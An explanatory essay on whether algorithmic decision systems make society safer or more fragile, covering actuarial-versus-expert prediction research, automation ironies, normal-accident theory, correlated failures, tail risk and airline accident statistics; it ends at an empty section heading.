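# Whether algorithmic systems make society safer or more fragile when they replace human decisions

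## The promise of control and the worry about dependence

An algorithmic system is software that makes a decision or strongly influences one. It may follow fixed rules, such as a points table that a parole board consults, or use an AI model that learns its behaviour from data. Institutions use these systems to fly airliners, drive taxis, trade shares, sort welfare claims, read medical scans, balance power grids and watch for missiles. Defenders expect fewer errors and firmer control than people manage alone. Critics fear that people come to depend on the systems, lose the ability to do the work themselves, and then face rarer but larger failures that nobody can handle. Both positions are older than modern AI. Researchers compared formulas with expert judgement in the 1920s, and by the early 1980s psychologists were writing about the people who still worked in automated control rooms.

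"Automation" can mean replacement or decision support. A system that replaces a person acts by itself, as when an autopilot holds a course. A decision support system advises a person who decides, as when a judge reads a risk score before setting bail. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because someone who has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day may end up approving all of them. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Where that tendency is strong, decision support amounts to replacement, even though a person formally approves each decision. A system that replaces a person usually has a fallback, meaning the people, equipment or procedure that takes over when the system fails.

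Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, objected to the idea that person and machine should simply work together, because the two can disagree. If an equation forecasts that an applicant will do well at dental school, and the dean's committee forecasts the opposite from the same file, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. So any decision-support arrangement contains a rule for disagreements, even if nobody has written it down, and a good deal depends on whether the person or the machine prevails.

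### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl had posed the underlying question in 1954, in the book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person, such as test scores, a case history and an interviewer's impressions. In clinical prediction, a trained person thinks the facts over and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, which Meehl's successors also call actuarial or mechanical, an equation, a table or a simple count produces the forecast. The two methods differ in how they combine the facts. An interviewer's impression can go into an equation just as a test score can.

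The oldest comparison known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age, crime and sentence, and counted how many pointed towards success. Prison psychiatrists also judged parolees. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's figures for two of them. When they predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Burgess's method. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for his method. The psychiatrists had also set some cases aside as doubtful, while Burgess's method produced a prediction for every parolee.

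Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study compared two ways of forecasting the first-quarter grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had both numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Among the women, the counsellors' forecasts correlated with actual grades at 0.69 and the clerk's at 0.70. Among the men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45.

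In another study of grades, by Melton, fourteen counsellors made forecasts for 543 freshmen, and their average error was larger than that of a two-variable equation. They still tended to do worse than the equation alone when they saw its forecast before making their own, though this result was of borderline significance. But the statistical table did help the weaker forecasters, who caught up with the good ones once they could use it.

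Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the statistical forecast was about as good as the expert's or better, and Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception relied on inflated statistics and was really a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalising because nearly all the studies concerned success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and they often included little information about how skilled the experts were.

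Four decades of further research strengthened the pattern. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had already reported the tally, counting a study for one side only if the margin was at least as large as the gap between 60 and 50 per cent correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The formula never had more information than the expert, and in most studies it had less. The eight studies that favoured the expert had nothing obvious in common, which disappointed the researchers, who had hoped to find areas where experts excel.

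One of Meehl's examples suggests that a crude count does well because people can judge the relevant features of a case but are bad at combining them. Skilled readers of case files rated specific features of each client, and a rough formula that combined their ratings forecast the client's progress with a correlation of 0.52 on new cases. When the same readers forecast progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another.

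These results are strong, but they cover only one kind of performance. The researchers measured accuracy case by case, mostly on people much like those in earlier records. A hit rate counts every miss equally, however much harm it does, and doesn't show how a method behaves when conditions change suddenly. Meehl gave the standard example of what a formula can miss, recounted in the encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl*. If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that the person has just broken a leg, the clinician should overrule the formula. Meehl thought that experts seldom have facts as clear as that, and so seldom have good grounds to overrule it. This seems right in ordinary practice. But in an epidemic or a market panic, the missing fact affects every case at once, and a formula fitted to earlier years can go wrong in all of them.

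### Noise in human judgement

A second argument for algorithms is based on disagreement among experts. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) distinguish two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, as with a bathroom scale that always reads too heavy. Noise is the variability of the errors, as with a scale that gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it.

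Their best-known evidence comes from a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 written cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed on average by more than three and a half years. In their own study of 48 underwriters at one large insurance company, executives expected two underwriters to price the same risk about 10 per cent apart, but the typical gap was 55 per cent. From the 1981 study, they infer that sentences vary even more in real courtrooms, because real cases are messier than written ones. This is plausible but cannot be tested directly, because a real defendant cannot be sentenced separately by dozens of judges.

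Some of this variation arises because some judges are harsher than others, and some comes from a judge's mood or fatigue. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue in *Noise* that the largest source is often a less obvious one, which is that judges differ in which cases they find serious. Two judges who are equally severe overall would therefore still rank the same defendants differently.

Bias and noise add up by a simple rule. If b is the average error and s is the standard deviation of the errors, the average squared error is b² + s². A bench whose sentences are all three years too long scores 9. So does a bench whose sentences are right on average but scatter with a standard deviation of three years. Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, quotes Kahneman's version of the point, that heavy noise "sets a ceiling about how accurate you can be". A fixed formula removes the scatter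 entirely, because the same inputs always produce the same output. (Many chatbots are an exception, since they pick their words partly at random.)

Sibony and Sunstein describe bias as error that people share and noise as error that they do not. If every court adopts one formula, they all share whatever error remains, and many cases can go wrong for the same reason.

In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, the Harvard legal scholar Sunstein expects algorithms to improve accuracy across a wide range of settings, but adds that even where they outperform people they are "usually not spectacularly superior". He also writes that they might fail to anticipate events such as a terrorist attack, a pandemic or a technological breakthrough. People are poor at forecasting these too, so this limitation does not give them an advantage over algorithms. An algorithm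 can be free of noise and still be unfair because, as Sunstein (2022) grants in *Governing by Algorithm?*, it can encode discrimination present in its data. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that officials should ask, case by case, whether a digital system would work better than the human process it replaces, rather than whether it is perfect.

### What automation leaves for the operator

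That test is easiest to apply while the machine is working. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to the people who must step in when it stops. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer's own mistakes can then become a major source of trouble. The operator is also left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and nobody may have planned much support for them.

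The operator now mostly watches the system and takes over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become a novice again. This loss of a human ability because a machine now does the task is called deskilling. When someone has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

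Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of monitors who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants manually would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form one, but an operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

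Monitoring an automatic system is difficult. Vigilance experiments showed that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the drift is beyond correction, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. More fundamentally, management asks operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides faster and uses more information than they can.

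Among the remedies Bainbridge discussed, automatic shutdown works where stopping the process is cheap and simple, but not for an aircraft in flight. Operators can take manual control for a short period in every shift or practise on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that no one has thought of. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

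Bainbridge was reasoning from laboratory studies and plant experience. She gave no accident rates, and an automated plant could show all of these ironies and still have fewer accidents than the hand-run plant it replaced. Her argument does lead to a testable prediction that the remaining accidents should cluster at the handover from machine to person, and increasingly so as experienced operators retire. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the same reasoning to office workers who supervise AI agents.

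### Accidents that safeguards cannot remove

Better training might help Bainbridge's operator, but the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any comparable remedy could make certain whole systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted technologies by complexity and coupling. Complexity is the degree to which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Coupling is tight when the links between parts are so direct and fast that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US government health agency, emphasizes that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain period. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled because a colleague can stand in for an absent lecturer and a dean can retract a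 bad decision.

Perrow's central case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room lamp showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators believed the reactor's cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor on its own, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

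Engineers usually add a safeguard after such an accident. Perrow argued that this can make matters worse, because each new device adds parts and therefore new ways for parts to interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Reorganising the staff is also difficult when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires operators on the spot to act on their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control.

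Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. This makes the theory hard to test, since thirty years without an accident would not refute it. The essay *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* adds the logical objection that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, so some event must still trigger an accident. The objection is fair but does little to weaken the practical claim, because large systems rarely lack small triggering events.

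Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to defy his theory, including air traffic control, nuclear power operations and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they acknowledged that earlier studies expected most organisations of this kind to "fail spectacularly at some point". The carriers mostly did not, although the researchers thought their flight operations too complex for any one person to know every task. They were surprised to see a good deal of flexibility in the carriers' daily work, despite the steep formal hierarchy. Similarly, later writers on high-reliability organisations described crews that report small errors promptly and, in an emergency, pass authority to whoever knows the problem best, whatever their rank.

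The Navy's record did improve, from 776 aircraft lost in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Those counts aren't adjusted for flying hours or fleet size, and aircraft design changed a great deal in between, so organisation explains only part of the improvement. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original researchers studied subunits that may not represent the larger organisations around them. Roberts proposed to call an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. This creates a selection problem, because organisations can meet that definition through luck as well as skill.

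The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of safety in the US nuclear arsenal. The absence of any accidental nuclear war seemed to support the high-reliability school, but Sagan found a string of close calls in the records. Safety measures had helped cause some of them, and organisations had often played such incidents down instead of learning from them. Sagan also explained how backups, a favourite tool of high-reliability engineering, can make a system less safe. They add complexity, people relax when they assume that someone else is checking, and managers who feel protected run the system faster.

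Both schools accept that complexity and tight coupling can produce disasters, but they disagree about whether good organisation can prevent them. Sagan's work shows that a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In the carrier research, flight-deck crews cope with the unexpected partly because they handle aircraft all day. An organisation that replaces such people with software may keep the speed and complexity but lose the practice, so the Berkeley group's reply to Perrow does little to answer Bainbridge's concern about automation.

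### Predictions that people act out

Helga Nowotny, a professor emerita of science and technology studies and former president of the European Research Council, worries about dependence on algorithms that appear to work. *In AI We Trust* (Nowotny, 2021) describes a paradox in which people use AI to "increase our control over the future and uncertainty", yet its predictions lead them to act as predicted, which reduces their agency. In her account, people see algorithms achieve striking results in rule-bound fields such as chess, credit them with similar powers over social life, and forget that every forecast is a probability. They then adjust their behaviour to the forecast and so make it come true.

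Because the data come from the past, the adjustment tends to make the future resemble it. Herzfeld, in *In AI We Trust*, a review of the book, takes Nowotny's main concern to be a slide into a future that the past largely determines. Nowotny's *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms* mentions unemployment offices among the institutions that now use predictive algorithms to sort people. Suppose such an office gives less help to people its software rates as unlikely to find work. Some of them then fail to find work because they got less help, and the software's measured accuracy rises.

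That possibility complicates the evidence for the promise, because an accuracy score means what it seems to mean only if the forecast leaves the outcome alone. Grove and Meehl suspected a related flaw in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, where hospital staff made the prognoses and a staff meeting later judged the results, probably to the benefit of the staff's score. (The formula won anyway.)

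Nowotny's argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how often people conform to a forecast. People's reactions can also make a forecast less reliable, as Sunstein observes of financial markets, where traders immediately build a good prediction into prices. So the effect Nowotny describes will be strong in some fields and absent or reversed in others.

Meehl's successors counted errors over thousands of routine cases, while Bainbridge, Perrow and Sagan wrote about the occasions when routine breaks down. Both groups can be right about the same system, since an autopilot or a risk score may prevent harm every ordinary day for years and still leave people in a worse position on the day it fails. Only actual cases can show whether the systems that reduce harm on ordinary days add to it when they fail, and whether the added harm outweighs the gains.

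## How to tell a safer system from a more fragile one

Made-up numbers can show how a system might be safer on average and still more fragile. Suppose a thousand people do the same job, and each makes a harmful error on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others. Together they make an average of 10 harmful errors a day, with a standard deviation of about 3. A day with 20 or more comes about once a year, and a day with 30 or more comes less than once in ten thousand years.

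Now suppose a thousand units running the same software replace these people. Each unit errs on 0.45 per cent of days, so four or five fail on an ordinary day. But on one day in 1,000, or roughly every three years, a common fault such as a bad update disables 500 units at once. Over 1,000 days the people produce about 10,000 failures and the software about 5,000, of which 500 fall on a single day. The software therefore averages about 5 failures a day, half the human figure, and an insurer who pays a fixed sum per failure should prefer it even after counting the bad day.

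The choice changes if harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures. Squaring each day's count and averaging over all days gives about 110 for the people and 277 for the software. An ordinary software day contributes about 25, but the bad day contributes more than 250,000, or about 252 per day when spread over 1,000 days. Fragility here means this tendency to suffer disproportionately large harm when a shock is large or unexpected.

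The reversal depends on the numbers. The software is still safer if harm grows with the number of disabled units raised to a power below about 1.7. Even if harm grows with the square of that number, the software is safer if the common fault disables fewer than about 290 units or strikes less than once in eight years. So the dispute between defenders and critics depends on how harm grows, how many units a shared fault can disable, and how often that happens.

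### When many failures at once are worse

The square follows from having a fixed number of people to make repairs. Suppose repair crews can restore c units a day and X units fail together. The last unit waits X/c days and the average unit waits half as long, so the total waiting time is X²/(2c). If crews restore 50 units a day, ten simultaneous failures cause one unit-day of waiting in total, while five hundred cause 2,500.

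Ambulances and hospital beds run out in the same way. Harm may then grow faster than the square, because patients get worse while they wait. Harm also grows quickly when units normally cover for one another. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to the next hospital, unless the computers there have failed too.

In other work, such as reading medical scans, each error hurts one person about as much whether or not similar errors happen elsewhere. The average is the right measure of this kind of harm, though the victims may still end up in one queue if they all need the same appeals tribunal or specialist.

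Simultaneous failures can be easier to fix than scattered ones. One software patch may restore all 500 units, while 500 separate human mistakes need 500 corrections, and people notice a mass failure sooner than a scattering of small ones. So a critic who assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures has to identify which resource runs out when many units fail at once.

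### Measuring how errors move together

Correlated failure means that many units fail at once because they share a cause. If n units each fail with probability p, and r is the average correlation between the failures of any two units, the variance of the number of failures is np(1−p)[1+(n−1)r]. The value of r is 0 if the units fail independently and 1 if they always all fail or all work.

With a thousand units, a small r has a large effect because the formula multiplies it by 999. In the software example, r is only about 0.05, which an engineer comparing two units would hardly notice, but it multiplies the variance by about 50 and raises the standard deviation to about 16.

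The comparison favored people too much because it treated their errors as independent. Snow, a holiday rush or bad training can affect many of them at once. By the same formula, if r among the people were just 0.017, their squared score would also be about 277 and the software's disadvantage would vanish. This could happen if they made about 49 errors on one snowy day in ten and about 6 on each of the other days. Their worst days would still be about a tenth as bad as the software's, so a study needs to examine the worst case as well as the correlation.

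The formula can also be read as an effective number of independent units, n/[1+(n−1)r], which approaches a ceiling of 1/r as n grows. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a study of false positives in AI-assisted science, gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, at which 100 trials and 1,000 trials each carry about as much information as ten independent ones. By the same measure, the thousand software units are worth about 20 independent units.

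Real models show similar overlap. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) examined groups of four AI models that outline structures in medical images. The models in each group were chosen to be different, but their failures overlapped so much that each group was worth only about 1.9 to 3.0 independent models, depending on the task. A hospital that used four such models to check each other would therefore have fewer than four independent checks.

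The most direct way to study correlation is to vary what the units share. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one did. Some of this overlap may come from the second agent carrying over the first one's mistake, but swapping in a different model reduced it significantly. Using a different model from another vendor made no significant further difference.

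Overlapping failures are a problem when one unit is supposed to back up another. The engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, covers the simplest case, in which the parts fail independently and the system works as long as one of them does. The chance that all the parts fail is then the product of their separate chances, so two units that each fail 1 per cent of the time should fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. If their failures overlapped as much as those of the identical agents, the figure would be about 0.95 per cent, and the second unit would add almost no protection.

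A chain is the opposite arrangement, because every part has to work. If the parts fail independently at rates F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ, the chain fails at a rate of 1 − (1−F₁)(1−F₂)…(1−Fₙ). A chain of twenty such parts, each 99 per cent reliable, fails about 18 per cent of the time. An automated decision may need a sensor, a data feed, a network connection, a cloud server and a model, so the system can be unreliable even if the model is excellent. Correlation between failures makes a chain more reliable. If all twenty parts failed on the same occasions, the chain would fail only 1 per cent of the time. Sharing components can therefore make each service more reliable while making it more likely that all services fail together.

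Something like this happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), describe financial instruments that seemed to offer each institution good returns with little risk, while almost nobody considered their effect on the whole system. An airline or hospital would make the same mistake with an algorithm if it checked only its own error rate.

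Using different software does not always solve the problem. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, build a mathematical model of many AI agents acting at once. They prove that the risk from a shared model does not shrink as the number of agents grows. They also show that agents running different models can still fail together if they copy each other more under stress, as investors do in a panic. They chose the parameters for illustration, so their results show that this can happen, but not how often.

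### Why disasters are hard to count

We can learn little about events that have not happened yet from even a perfect count of past failures. If an event has probability p in each of N independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1−p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the event's rate at about 3/N after N trials without one. A thousand operations without a death are therefore compatible with a death rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

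*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's taxis, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when the report came out.

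That is the easier case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, they would need about 11 billion miles. Larger improvements are easier to detect, and by the same formula a fleet that halved the death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles.

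Safety can be measured sooner by counting more common events. Safety engineer Peter Bishop replied on a mailing list to Kalra and Paddock's RAND report. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still be there to stop a crash from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. The RAND report's figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million miles.

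Counting crashes is a sensible way to learn about ordinary driving. But it is a reliable guide to deaths only if the share of crashes that are fatal stays about the same. A fragile system might have fewer crashes overall but more that are terrible, in which case the crash count would improve while the risk of a disaster grew.

Shared software makes this harder, because the rule of three requires independent trials. A thousand units running for a year provide 365,000 unit-days of evidence about errors that units make separately, but only 365 days of evidence about a fault that hits them all. To show that such a fault strikes less than once in 1,000 days, an operator needs about 3,000 days (more than eight years) without one, and a bigger fleet doesn't shorten the wait. By then the operator will have replaced the software many times, and each new version may bring new faults.

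### Heavy tails

So far the loss on a bad day has been fixed, but in reality it varies, and some kinds of loss vary enormously. Tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses, named after the thin end of the curve that shows how often each size of loss occurs. In a light-tailed distribution, such as that of human heights, the extremes add little to the average, while in a heavy-tailed one a few enormous events can account for most of the average.

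In one heavy-tailed case, the smallest loss is 1 and the chance of a loss larger than x is 1/x^1.1. The true average is 11. Only one loss in 1,000 is larger than about 534, but losses that large account for more than half of the average. About 37 per cent of records of 1,000 losses include no loss above 534. An analyst with such a record would typically calculate an average of about 5 instead of 11, and would have no sign that anything was missing. If the losses followed an exponential curve, a standard light-tailed model, the largest 0.1 per cent of losses would account for less than 1 per cent of the average.

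Failures that spread are one source of heavy tails. Suppose each failed unit brings down m others on average. If m is below 1, a single failure eventually disables an average of 1/(1−m) units, including the first. That is 2 units when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. If m is above 1, the failure can spread through much of the system, as Nagaraj and Lee find in their model. A company that adds a few more connections between its units may therefore see no change for years and then suffer a loss far larger than any in its records.

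Nagaraj and Lee conclude that estimating the probability of such events is the wrong goal, because the events are too rare and too changeable. They recommend stress tests like those run by bank supervisors, who assume a bad event and work out how much damage it would do. An engineer can find out how many units would stop if a particular server failed without knowing how often it will fail. In the worked example, if the answer were 500, the only remaining question would be whether such a failure is likely more than once in eight years.

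This argument can be taken too far. If no record could ever count in favour of a system, critics could reject every new technology by saying that its disaster has not come yet. Human institutions also have heavy tails, including wars, famines and financial panics that involved no software, so a long record of human decisions can also mislead.

### Five tests

Five questions follow, and the same five apply to every case from airliners to missile warning.

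| Test | What to find out | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | Harm per mile, patient, trade or decision | Counting incidents without counting the activity behind them |
| Worst case | The largest loss so far, and the largest plausible one | Treating the worst event so far as the worst possible |
| Correlation | How many units fail together, and what they share | Assuming that different brands fail independently |
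| Fallback | How quickly and how well people or backups take over | Assuming that a person who is present can do the job |
| Human baseline | How people did, or would have done, at the same task in the same conditions | Comparing the system with a perfect human, or with figures from long ago |

Even average harm can be hard to establish. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from the US road-safety institute IIHS, companies must report crashes involving self-driving vehicles to the federal regulator, but not how many miles the vehicles drive or whether a human driver was behind the wheel for those miles. Without the mileage, it is impossible to tell whether a given number of crashes is a good or bad record.

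The human baseline also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A self-driving car that only matched the 1994 rate would have been less safe than human drivers in 2013. They also cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported. If a company logs every scrape its cars are in while human drivers report only serious crashes, the cars will look worse than they are.

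Fallback arrangements often get the least attention. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits expected loss into three parts: the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. The second part depends on things an operator can measure, such as how quickly staff detect a fault, whether they can override the system, and how long it takes to shut down.

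Suppose people err in 1 per cent of cases, and colleagues catch enough of the errors that only 40 per cent do harm. That makes 4 harmful errors per 1,000 cases. A machine that errs in only 0.45 per cent of cases also causes about 4 if 90 per cent of its errors go uncaught, so its greater accuracy does not reduce the harm.

Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation has no effect on how often the system fails. That is reasonable when an operator is deciding how closely to supervise one piece of software, but it leaves out the main argument for replacing people, that the software makes fewer errors. They illustrate the method with a single trading disaster and infer a 98 per cent chance of failure from the size of the loss. The frequency of failures cannot be estimated from one event, so the 98 per cent figure is not evidence of how likely failure is.

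A backup can make a system much more reliable if it works when needed. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer runs for 30 months on average before failing. The computer has a 45 per cent chance of lasting through a two-year mission. Adding an identical spare that stays switched off until needed raises the chance of having a working computer throughout to 81 per cent. This calculation assumes that the spare is as good as new when it is switched on. Human backups are different because, as Bainbridge argued, people lose skill while they wait.

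Nagaraj and Lee prove that when an action is irreversible and nobody can stop it before it happens, monitoring and recovery plans do nothing, and only prevention helps. Their proof depends on a reviewer being unable to block the action, and they accept that the conclusion weakens where a reviewer can. For example, a payment held for an hour for approval carries a different risk from one sent immediately.

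### Studies that could settle the question

A randomised trial assigns each case by chance to the algorithm or to people. It is the best way to measure average harm, and it provides a human baseline from the same period and kind of case. But it can easily miss fragility. In the worked example, a one-year trial of all thousand units would have a 69 per cent chance of including no common fault, and the software would then do better than people on both the average and the squared score.

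Small trials can also understate how long the common fault would take to repair after full adoption. If only 100 of the thousand posts used the software, the fault would disable about 50 units, and the repair crews could restore them in a day. With the software in all thousand posts, repairs would take ten days. Even an honestly run trial may test the software only while most of the old system is still available to help.

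When hospitals or regions adopt a system at different dates, researchers can study its effects at scale by comparing the change in early adopters with the change over the same period in places that have not adopted it yet. This removes the effect of trends that affect everyone, such as safer cars. The comparison fails if the early adopters were already improving faster than the rest. Researchers should also compare the worst weeks as well as the averages, and follow the staff for years, since skills may take that long to fade.

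When a system goes down for a reason unrelated to the work, the outage is a natural experiment in how well people manage without it. Researchers can compare harm during the outage with harm on similar days when the system was working, to see how useful it is. They should also compare it with harm before the system arrived, to see whether people have become worse at working without it. A hospital might do badly in an outage only because it has gone back to its old, worse methods, so only a result below the old standard is evidence of dependence. Systems often fail when demand is high or the weather is bad, and researchers may then blame the outage for harm that the demand or weather caused.

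Drills avoid the problem of timing because the operator chooses when to switch the system off. The operator can then measure how long people take to notice, take over and restore normal work. However, staff will do better if they know a drill is coming, and drills can't rehearse faults that nobody has imagined. For both reasons, a failed drill is stronger evidence that a system is fragile than a successful drill is that it is safe.

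Near-miss records make up for the shortage of disasters. If near misses are a hundred times as common as accidents, researchers can detect a change in their rate with about a hundredth of the data. This is Bishop's idea again, and it too works only if the ratio of near misses to accidents stays stable. Reports may rise because danger has increased or because staff are reporting more honestly, and organisations may play such incidents down, as Sagan found.

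Both sides should be able to say in advance which results would change their minds. Replacement would be hard to defend if, over a long period with bad days included, the algorithmic system caused more total harm than people did under the same conditions. Outages that did more damage than the old manual system ever did would also count heavily against it, as would stress tests in which one fault disabled more units than the fallback could handle. Defenders could not then dismiss each disaster as a bug already fixed, because the next fault shared by many units will usually be a new one.

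The critics' case would be seriously weakened if large shared faults occurred and total harm, including harm from the queues they caused, still stayed below the level under human decision-making. It would also be weaker if staff handled outages and surprise drills as well as their predecessors had, or if human errors were as correlated as the software's. A critic who still expected disaster would then have to say how large and how frequent it would be.

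## Airline cockpits

Airliners offer the longest record of automation taking over a skilled job, and one of the best documented, because investigators publish detailed accounts of crashes. Even the first jet airliners of the 1950s had simple autopilots, so researchers have no jets flown entirely by hand to use as a baseline and can only compare aircraft that have more automation with aircraft that have less.

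An autopilot holds a target that the crew has chosen, such as a heading, an altitude or a route stored in the navigation computer. It makes the constant small corrections that a pilot would otherwise make by hand. A companion system, the autothrust, sets engine power.

Fly-by-wire operates even when a pilot is steering. In older aircraft, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface to produce the manoeuvre the pilot has asked for.

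Flight-envelope protection adds limits to that calculation. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. If a pilot pulls back too hard, the computers raise the nose only as far as they can without stalling the aircraft. Airbus and Boeing differ on whether pilots should be able to override these limits. On Airbus jets, pilots cannot do so while the system is working normally, whereas Boeing designed its 777 and 787 so that pilots can by pulling or pushing hard enough.

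### Accident rates by generation

The main evidence that this automation saves lives comes from accident statistics. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. Each rate below is a ten-year average ending around the date shown.

| Generation | In service from | Main additions | Fatal accidents per million flights |
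|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 (early 1980s) |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 (late 2000s) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

Fourth-generation jets made about 21 million flights in 2025. At their fatal accident rate, that many flights would produce about one fatal accident a year, compared with about three at the third generation's rate.

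Flying as a whole has also become safer. IATA, the airlines' trade association, whose figures include propeller aircraft, counted 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. The fatal accident rate fell by more than a third, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Results for a single year are much less informative. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven the year before. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, includes a different set of flights, and its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* counted four, down from ten. But deaths in ICAO's count rose from 296 to 387, because one crash killed 260 people. The death toll in a typical year now depends on whether one or two very large accidents occur, as expected once an industry has removed most of the small ones.

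### How much of the gap is due to automation

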